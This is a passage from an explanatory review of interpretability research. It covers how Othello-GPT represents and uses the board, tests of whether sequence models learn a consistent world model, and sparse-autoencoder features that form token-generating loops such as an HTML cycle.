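To test whether the model uses this direction, they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. The average error, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. So the direction affects the predictions, though less reliably than the directions for the board do.

For each position in a game, Nanda and colleagues also found the first layer from which their probes could read all 64 squares correctly, and the first layer whose activations, fed straight to the model's output step, gave exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the halfway point, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make the legal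 moves playable.

At this stage, a rule that tracks little more than the empty squares may often be enough to predict moves, but the model still uses its internal board. Edits to positions after move 30 still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for predicting moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

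### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager, went down to single neurons and found that many of them follow explicit local rules. Its title states the claim that the model computes the board with many such rules instead of one general procedure. The example that Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* is neuron L1N421, which is neuron 421 in the MLP of the second layer (the numbering starts at 0). Its rule is:

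If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The four squares run down one column from the top edge of the board. D4 is one of the centre squares, which always hold a disc, so the rule does not need to check it. "Yours" means the colour of the player who just played A4.

Suppose black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move traps both white discs, so B4, C4 and D4 all end up black. White moves next, so all three are "yours", and the rule is right. Now suppose B4 is white, C4 is black and D4 is white. The move traps only B4, so B4 and C4 end up black, but D4 stays white and is "mine" for the next player. The rule does not depend on the discs' colours, so it wrongly marks D4 as "yours".

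The model can still get D4 right because this neuron's output is only one term in a sum. If the neuron adds 1 towards "yours" on D4 and other components add 3 towards "mine", the probe will still classify D4 as "mine". A set of such rules can produce an accurate board even though each is sometimes wrong, as long as their mistakes rarely coincide.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules like this one. For every MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation using at most four yes/no tests per prediction. The tests could check the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, which they call layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Rule-based neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where many of them detect a pattern that makes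 a particular move legal. Brodjian and colleagues' board edits stop working from the sixth layer onward, as expected if the model is already turning the board into moves there.

A tree could fit a neuron's activations well by tracking something that is only correlated with what the neuron computes, so Singh and colleagues also intervened on the model. It still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the activations of the well-predicted neurons with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

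In a more specific test, they chose two patterns of three squares for each square that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set to zero the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| Effect on the move's probability (48 squares outside the central 4 × 4) | Pattern of the removed neurons | Other pattern |
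|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases falling below 10% of the original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of cases falling below 1% of the original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching pattern. This fits how often the move lost nearly all its probability, but the average fall is only twice as large. In about two thirds of the cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must also support it. They acknowledge this, and add that a tree limited to four questions will miss longer rules and that some computations may be spread over many neurons or attention heads. They also cite a 2025 post by Jim Maar describing circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not take the form of rules.

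The local rules and the edit results are compatible because they mostly concern different steps. The rules describe how the early layers compute the board, and the edits show that later layers use it. The model can therefore store a board even if it computes that board through a collection of special cases. Singh and colleagues also found no sign of a second copy of the board. After the sixth layer, they erased the probe's directions for each square and trained a new probe. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than chance, compared with 99.4% before the erasure.

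Local rules may explain why edits work on unreachable boards. A neuron that checks three squares on a diagonal responds to those squares whether or not a legal game could produce the rest of the board. But local rules count against the stronger idea that the model has learned the general rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere. A general rule would work equally well on every line of the board, while a collection of special cases can fail on a pattern that was rare in training.

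## Testing whether the board works as a world model

If Othello-GPT computes its board with many local rules, it may handle some legal positions correctly and fail on others. Researchers can look for such failures without examining the network's internals, by checking whether the moves it allows always fit one board and one set of rules.

Researchers use "world model" in two ways, and what these checks can settle depends on which is meant. Some mean a readable state, a board that a probe can recover from the activations. Singh and colleagues use the term this way when they write that Othello-GPT first updates its world model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Others mean a working model of the game, which the network applies consistently, regardless of the moves that led to a position, and can reuse for new tasks. Li and colleagues define a world model as a model of the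 process that produces the sequences, which is closer to a working model, but their probes and edits mainly test whether a readable board exists and affects the next move. A network could have a readable board and still lack a working model, for example if it sometimes chose moves without using the board.

### One board, one set of continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the game as a finite automaton. A network recovers the automaton if, after any legal list of moves, the continuations it allows are exactly the legal ones. In principle, checking single moves is enough, because a continuation is legal when each of its moves is legal at the time it is played.

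Real networks make some errors, and one whose next moves are nearly always legal may still hold no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. If the board has seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

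The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, suggests a better test. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two states can be told apart by a continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be several moves long. A model that tracks the state must therefore meet two requirements, which Vafa and colleagues call compression and distinction. Compression means that the model allows the same continuations after any two move lists that lead to the same state. Distinction means that when two move lists lead to different states, the model recognizes which continuations are legal after only one of them.

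A smaller game with two columns, L and R, that hold two discs each can illustrate how the scores work. The continuation RR is legal after the opening L but not after the opening R, because the right column would then need to hold three discs. A test of only the next move cannot tell the two openings apart, since both columns are still open after either one. The continuations that are legal after L and become illegal after R only at their last move are RR, LRR and RLR.

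Now take a faulty model with only one rule: a column is full if the last two discs both went into it.

| Continuation | Real rules, after L | Real rules, after R | Faulty model, after L | Faulty model, after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | legal | illegal | allowed | forbidden |
| LRR | legal | illegal | allowed | allowed |
| RLR | legal | illegal | allowed | allowed |

Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of the real separating continuations that also separate the two openings in the model. Here it is 1/3. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are real. The model has only one, RR, and it is real, so precision is 1.

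The compression score uses pairs of move lists that reach the same board. LLR and RLL both leave the left column full and one disc in the right column. The faulty model outputs L as a legal move after LLR but not after RLL, so it scores 0 on this pair.

Networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They sampled 30 continuations for each pair of move lists, and one mismatch was enough to fail the compression test. They applied the test to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

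| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games therefore comes close to a working model of Othello, according to a test that doesn't use its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) says the 2024 study showed that generative models fail to learn the automaton, which is too broad a claim for this model. The paper's warning that probes might wrongly suggest that a model is sound is better supported.

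The score of 0.00 for the championship model is harder to interpret. Some legal moves are so weak that no tournament player would choose them, so a model that imitates these players should give those moves a probability below 1%. Two move orders may also suggest players of different strength, which would justify predicting different moves on the same board. Vafa and colleagues also sampled the boards from simulated random games, which look little like championship play.

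### Replacing some of the moves

A second experiment avoids most of these problems because it only tests whether the model's own moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each model play out games, but replaced some of its moves with either a random legal move or the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of games with no illegal move.

| Chance of replacing each move | Championship model, random replacement | Championship model, lowest-ranked replacement | Random-game model, random replacement | Random-game model, lowest-ranked replacement |
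|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

A game has up to 60 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 45% of games contain at least one replacement. With random replacements, 34% of the championship model's games went wrong, or roughly three out of four games that contained a replacement. The model could continue games like those in its training data but usually failed on legal games that strong players would never play.

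Li's results don't really support Vafa and colleagues' claim that earlier tests rated the two models as similar. The championship model made far more illegal moves, and the best probe misread about six squares of its board per position, compared with about one for the other model. Errors of that size could easily produce illegal moves, so the championship model may fail because its internal board is less accurate. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a network can have a good readable board without a working world model.

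The study's transformers trained on street directions in Manhattan show this more clearly. One of them learned from random walks through the street map. A linear probe identified this model's current intersection correctly 99% of the time. The model scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the two distinction measures but only 0.50 on compression, meaning that for half of the states it allowed different routes after two sets of directions that led to the same place. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the same model scored 100% on compression.

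The choice of a 1% threshold matters here too. This model's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. But the lower threshold also reduced its distinction recall to 0.11, so no threshold tested made the model look consistent on all three scores.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A working model should also be reusable. Someone who knows where the discs are can quickly learn to answer a new question about them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. Unlike the linear probes, this method does not read the activations.

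The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled positions, meaning they briefly continue its training on the new task. Then they record the labels it predicts for other positions and repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels. The same board always has the same label, so a network that extrapolates from the board should predict the same label for every move order that leads to it, and its predictions for different boards should vary independently.

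With m(x) for the label that the fine-tuned network predicts after a move list x, the two scores are

R = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same board)

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to different boards).

For example, suppose a network is fine-tuned on four sets of labels and predicts 1, 0, 1, 1 for one move order and 1, 0, 0, 1 for another that reaches the same board. The predictions agree in three of four cases, so R for this pair is 0.75. A network that gave every position the same label would have a perfect R but a D of 0, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

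They tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a simpler problem called a lattice, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. An RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2 all update a running state as they read each token, while a transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. For each kind, the table compares a network fine-tuned from random weights (left of the arrow) with one that had first learned to predict next moves (right).

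| Network | Othello, R | Othello, D | Lattice, R | Lattice, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 |

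The lattice scores here are for a line of five positions. Scores were high with two positions and fell as the line grew longer, and the transformer did consistently worse than the other designs. On Othello, pretraining to predict moves made every network except the transformer more likely to give the same board the same label. Pretraining also made all five networks worse at separating different boards. Still, the top move of every pretrained network was legal more than 99% of the time.

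Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as their starting point for new tasks, and suggest that the networks instead group positions by which moves are legal. To test this, the researchers computed D separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, D was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched the real board's.

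This counts against a fully reusable model of the game, but other results in the same study make that conclusion look too strong, because some of what the networks learned from predicting moves carried over to questions about discs. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three meaningful questions about the board. In every design, networks that had first learned to predict moves did better on all three than networks that started from random weights. The transformer judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy when it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% when it had not. For judging whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%.

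They also report that networks with higher scores on the inductive bias probe learned these questions better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculated from the published tables, the correlation between probe score and accuracy is about −0.96 on the question of whether black has more discs along the edges, so networks with higher scores did worse on it. Most of this correlation comes from the RNN with random weights, whose combined score is about 23 while the others range from 1.4 to 4.5, but the correlation is still negative without it. The Othello data therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will reuse what it has learned.

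The random labels may also make D too strict. The Othello test used ten-move openings, in which different boards share most of their squares. A network that processes the board square by square might well give similar boards similar labels, which would lower D even though the network was using the board. A low R is harder to explain this way, because identical boards should always get the same label.

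### Illegal moves

The rules of Othello limit which boards can follow a given board, so a working model of the game should also respond differently to legal and illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* divides illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping a disc, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

The study first measures how often the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games makes illegal moves. According to the appendix, the model has a 7.1% chance of making at least one illegal move by move 58, an average of about 0.13% per move. The main text instead presents 7.1% as the probability that the next move is illegal. When the researchers sampled 1,000 complete games, 11.5% contained an illegal move. The 7.1% figure leaves out positions where a player has to miss a turn, which may explain part of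 the gap.

These error rates are much higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues measured, but their figure covers only the model's most probable move. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move, and even small probabilities add up over a whole game.

Next, the researchers inserted illegal moves into simulated games of random legal play and trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which chose between "legal" and three kinds of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although these should be the easiest violations to notice. Legality can thus be read from the activations much as the board can, but the study did not change the activations to test whether the model uses this information.

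The study also tries to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. Let zₜ be the activation vector at move t. The detector measures how far the vector has moved since the previous move,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

and compares this distance with its average μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at the same point in legal games:

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.

A shorter step than usual gives a higher g. The detector takes the average of g over the four moves starting at t and subtracts the average over the four moves before t. A high result is a sign that move t was illegal.

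The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. If two illegal moves score 3 and 1 and two legal moves score 2 and 0, the illegal move scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector reached about 0.68 for all illegal moves, about 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and about 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. With the most balanced threshold, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged about 32% of legal ones. Computing the step from the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC to about 0.75.

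The size of the step therefore carries some information about legality, but far too little to flag illegal moves reliably. Another experiment, in the appendix, tests more directly whether the internal board follows the rules. The researchers collected 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move from the same position that leaves the disc alone. After each move, they used a probe to score the disc as "mine" or "yours" and measured the gap between the two scores. This gap differed by about 14 on average between the two moves, on a scale where a gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. The internal board therefore changes when the rule for trapping discs requires it. This is good evidence for part of a working model, although it covers only moves that flip a single disc.

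### What would count as understanding

Philosophers have used Othello-GPT to argue about whether networks trained on sequences merely repeat patterns. In the extreme case, a network would work like the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which produces intelligent replies by looking them up in an enormous table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that Othello-GPT is unlikely to work this way, because the model still predicted legal moves after Li and colleagues edited its internal board, and it could not have stored answers for those cases.

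This is a good argument against the idea that Othello-GPT memorized whole games. It is weaker against the idea that the model learned many local rules, since those can also work on boards that were not in its training data. The argument supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board in a readable form and uses that representation, but it does not establish how general the model's rules are.

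Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate these claims. Their lowest tier, conceptual understanding, requires features that unify different appearances of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding adds connections between features that represent facts and track changes. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts, so the model no longer depends on memorising each one. They also count a feature as a representation only if it helps cause the behaviour it is supposed to explain, rather than merely correlating with it.

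By these standards, the board edits are much better evidence than the probes alone, and Othello-GPT's changing board fits the middle tier fairly well. A collection of local rules would not count as principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz expect higher mechanisms to coexist with simple heuristics in the same model, so it is more useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether the whole model understands.

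Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets conditions that do not mention minds at all. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable links connect the terms of that model to the real thing, and if the system can derive predictions from it. Freeborn explains the difference from memorising in terms of compression. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

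L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description, for example in bits. A list of every game compresses nothing. A short program with the rules of Othello compresses a great deal, because L(H) is tiny and the only thing left to record is which legal move each player chose. A network with 25 million parameters that relies on many overlapping special cases falls somewhere in between.

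Freeborn also requires the compressed regularities to hold across other data from the same source, because a system can compress accidental patterns in its training data. The championship model fails this test badly when a move is replaced, even though the replacement changes only the style of play, not the rules of Othello. The random-game model does far better.

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often do understand a subject, but in locally reliable fragments and with internal variables that don't match the subject's natural ones. Othello-GPT's local rules resemble these fragments. It is less clear whether its variables are mismatched. It represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, but those categories suit a player choosing a move.

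If "world model" means a board that can be read from inside the network, there is also evidence from models other than Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict Othello moves. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and say that the models learned very similar board features. They call this considerably stronger evidence for the Othello world model hypothesis than earlier work provided. The results strengthen the case that networks of different designs come to represent the board, but showing that a network has a consistent working model requires the other kind of test, in which different move orders lead to the same position.

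## Features that generate HTML in the manner of an automaton

Probing for the Othello board requires knowing in advance that it has 64 squares and what each can hold. Nobody has a comparable list of features for ordinary text, so Bricken and colleagues studied their one-layer language model with a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without needing them specified beforehand. Some of these features activate one another in a cycle as the model writes, and one such cycle produces HTML.

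### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that every activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the activation of that feature, and b is a constant vector. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary. The autoencoder has to learn the dictionary and also work out, for each x, which few entries to use. It does this in two steps. The encoder computes the feature activations,

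f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them,

x̂ = W_d f + b.

The columns of W_d are the directions. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with the total activation, and the researcher chooses its strength λ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it exactly with a single activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the description with one feature, which is the right one if a single cause drove both neurons. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise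 halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The penalty also makes the activation slightly too small. If only the third feature is active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder gives 4.5 instead of 5. Later designs try to correct this shrinkage.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons in their model's MLP layer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and they studied one with 4,096 in most detail. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

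The team deliberately avoided stronger methods for learning dictionaries because such methods might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should separate features about as well as the network does.

No single metric measured how well a dictionary of features worked. Bricken and colleagues tried one based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead combined several checks: reading the features, counting how often each was active, measuring the reconstruction error, and testing on toy models whose true features they knew.

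### Do the features belong to the model?

An autoencoder learns from a network's activations, which depend on the training text as well as the network. An easily interpreted feature could therefore reflect a pattern in that text and have nothing to do with what the network does.

The team's best-documented features respond to unusual kinds of text. One of them, A/1/3450 (transformer A, dictionary 1, feature 3450), responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so the label fits strong activations much better than weak ones, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture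 of non-English languages.

The features' effects on the output are better evidence. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP layer's output goes almost directly to the step that scores each possible next token, so a feature with activation f adds roughly f × v to a token's score, where v is a fixed number for that feature and token. If f = 3 and v = 0.5, the score rises by 1.5, which multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 4.5. The autoencoder is trained without access to the weights that determine v, yet the Arabic feature raises the scores of tokens that make up Arabic script, and subtracting the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

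As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the model and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new dictionary's features responded to one token, such as "file" or "span", and the team could make little sense of the rest. Training the transformer must therefore have added structure that the text alone does not supply.

### Loops that run through the text

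Every feature in this model can be described by the tokens that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. When some tokens are in both groups, the feature forms a loop, because it raises the probability of tokens that activate it again.

The simplest loop has one feature. In the 512-feature dictionary, A/0/45 is active throughout base64 strings, which encode binary data, such as an image in an email, as letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature raises the probability of tokens that could plausibly come next, such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model generates one of these, the feature is active again at the next step. If each step had a 95% chance of continuing, the base64 string would last 20 tokens on average.

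Two features can together generate variable names in the style of `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. A/0/207 is active on text in capitals and makes an underscore likely to come next. A/0/358 is active on underscores and makes another word in capitals likely. If each word is one token, the two features can alternate for as long as the model keeps producing these tokens.

Some writing systems produce a similar alternation because the tokenizer splits some of their letters in two. The model's vocabulary has no single token for the Tamil letter ண, for example, so the letter becomes two tokens. The first roughly specifies a block of the character table, and the second specifies the letter within that block. One feature is active on the first kind of token and predicts the second kind, and another is active on the second kind and predicts the first.

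Chinese is less regular, because common characters have their own token and others are split into two. One feature is active on the first half of a split character and predicts a second half. The other is active on second halves and on whole characters, because either can be followed by a whole character or the first half of a split one. This feature treats both cases as one state, as redundant states in an automaton can be merged.

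The HTML system has four features. Bricken and colleagues illustrate it with a sample of the kind it might generate, `<div>\n\t\t<span>`, in which `\n` is a line break and `\t` a tab. They identify A/0/20 as the feature for "<" in HTML, and mention that A/0/0 can lead to tokens such as `href`. In HTML, `href` comes after the name of a tag, as in `<a href=…>`, so A/0/0 presumably responds to tag names. The order of the sample implies the roles of the other two. If the line break and tabs count as one token, the run goes like this:

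| Latest token | Active feature | What it makes likely next |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | A/0/20 | a tag name, here `div` |
| `div` | A/0/0 | the end of the tag, `>` |
| `>` | the feature for the end of a tag | whitespace, here `\n\t\t` |
| `\n\t\t` | the feature for whitespace between tags | the start of a new tag, `<` |
| `<` | A/0/20 | a tag name, here `span` |
| `span` | A/0/0 | the end of the tag, `>` |

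After the last row the cycle can start again. The table shows only the main path. If the model writes `href` after a tag name, it should then write an equals sign, a quotation mark and a web address, but none of the four features describes that sequence. Bricken and colleagues call this a striking shortcoming of their smallest dictionary.

The same character can also belong to a different loop. In logs of IRC, an old internet chat system, "<" opens a user's name, and the features for these logs might generate a line such as `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`. A feature that depended only on the latest token would respond the same way to this "<" and to the one in a web page. The attention heads, which run before the MLP layer, must therefore bring in information from earlier tokens.

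These descriptions come from reading which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it promotes, and the samples illustrate the idea. A stronger test would remove one feature from a loop while the model writes and check whether the loop breaks at the predicted point. For example, without the whitespace feature, the model should still finish its tags but start new ones less often.

### Neither a circuit nor a true automaton

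The only link between one step of the loop and the next is the token that the model has written. A one-layer transformer runs attention first and the MLP layer second, so nothing the MLP layer computes at one position can reach a later position through the network. In a circuit, by contrast, weights carry one feature's activation to the next feature.

The loop therefore operates only while the model is generating text. When the model reads a finished web page, the same four features become active in the same order, but none of them causes the next, because each token comes from the page regardless of what the model predicted.

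The loop these features form when the model generates HTML is a by-product of training. The model learned to predict the next token of existing text, not of text it had written itself. Web pages contain tag names after "<" and whitespace after many tags, so a feature that predicts either one lowers the loss on its own. Bricken and colleagues point out that this could change with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own output. Features in such a model might adapt to one another across the tokens it generates.

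A true automaton also stores nothing except its current state. This model reads back through the whole text at every step, and several features can be active at once. It also generates symbols, sampling them at random according to its probabilities, while an automaton only reads them. The loops are closer to a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) recovered strict automata from transformers trained on simple formal languages. These were Moore machines, which attach an output to each state.

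### Closing tags

HTML tags nest like brackets. Most need a closing tag, and the closing tags must come in reverse order. For example, `<div><span>` needs `</span></div>`. Tags can be nested to any depth, so no finite automaton can match them all.

A machine with ten states that starts afresh on each of eleven texts, consisting of zero to ten copies of `<div>`, must finish at least two of them in the same state. If those are the texts with three and seven copies, the machine will treat whatever follows them identically. If it accepts three closing tags as completing the page after the first text, it will also accept them after the second, where four tags are still open. The same argument holds for any finite number of states, so no such machine can check that every tag is closed when tags can be nested to any depth.

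Tag names make the number of states grow much faster than the depth. With three possible names, there are 3⁴ = 81 different lists of four open tags, and each needs a different sequence of closing tags. A machine that handles every depth from zero to four needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 states just to track the open tags.

The four-feature system doesn't keep track of open tags. Its whitespace feature makes a new "<" likely whether or not earlier tags have been closed, and the sample opens two tags and closes neither. The full model may not have this limit. Real pages nest tags only so deep, so a large enough automaton could handle nearly all of them, and an attention head could in principle look back to the last unclosed tag.

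### What happens in larger dictionaries

The four features come from a dictionary no larger than the layer. In larger dictionaries, each feature splits into several more specific ones, and the loops become more complicated. For base64, a dictionary of 512 features has one feature, a dictionary of 4,096 has three, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

Two of the three base64 features show what the extra detail can mean. A/1/2357 is mostly active on letters and A/1/2364 on digits. Both make nearly the same tokens more likely, except that the digit feature raises the probability of digits much less. This is because two digits in a row, such as 8 and 9, would normally reach the model as the single token "89", so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another one. The one-feature loop thus becomes two linked features, in which letters can lead to letters or digits, but digits lead mainly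 to letters.

The third, A/1/1544, seemed to have no rule at first, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Nobody had been looking for this feature, as was also true of the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

Feature splitting extends well beyond base64. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different kinds of text. The small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has a separate feature for machine learning papers, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Large dictionaries also contain chains of features, each leading to the next, that seem to store a single phrase. One chain reproduces part of "MERCHANTABILITY or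 FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences.

The number of states in the HTML system therefore depends on the dictionary. It is four with 512 features and would be higher with 4,096. An automaton with no redundant states has a fixed number of states, determined by the language it recognises, but these systems have no fixed number. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary returns a summary of each cluster. On this view, the four-feature loop is a coarse but fair approximation of the ideal features. They also consider it possible that there is no correct number of features.

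The sparsity penalty may cause part of the splitting. A network could represent "the" in physics text with two features, one for "the" and one for physics text, or with a single feature for the combination. The single feature means fewer active features, so the penalty favors it whether or not the network works that way. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the network does work that way to some extent, because two separate features can only add their effects on the output, while a combined one can predict "Lagrangian" more sharply. Activations from ordinary text cannot easily settle the question, because nobody knows which features the network has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, but moving to bigger models cannot settle the question either.

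### Dictionaries on game boards

For a board game, researchers can list in advance many of the features that a good dictionary should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. They used the residual stream after the sixth layer, only when white was about to move, so that "mine" always meant white.

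They listed one property for each combination of square and kind of piece, such as "there is a knight on F3". That makes 128 properties for Othello and 768 for chess, not counting empty squares. They then computed two scores.

Coverage measures the extent to which each property has its own feature. For each property, the researchers found the feature that detects it best and recorded that feature's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms. Coverage is the average of these scores.

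Board reconstruction tests whether the full board can be recovered from the features together. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that, when active, correctly indicates a given board property at least 95% of the time. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as present if any of its reliable features was active, then compared the result with the real board.

The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose I have a disc on E6 in 100 positions. One feature is active in the 50 where I also have a disc on E5, and another is active in the other 50. Neither is active when I have no disc on E6. Each has an F1 score of only 0.67, because it is inactive in half of these positions, but together they identify all 100.

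| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries therefore capture most of the board, but not with a separate feature for each square. This also explains why an earlier experiment, described in the companion post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, found that only 33 of the 192 possible square states had a single feature that matched them with few misses and few false alarms.

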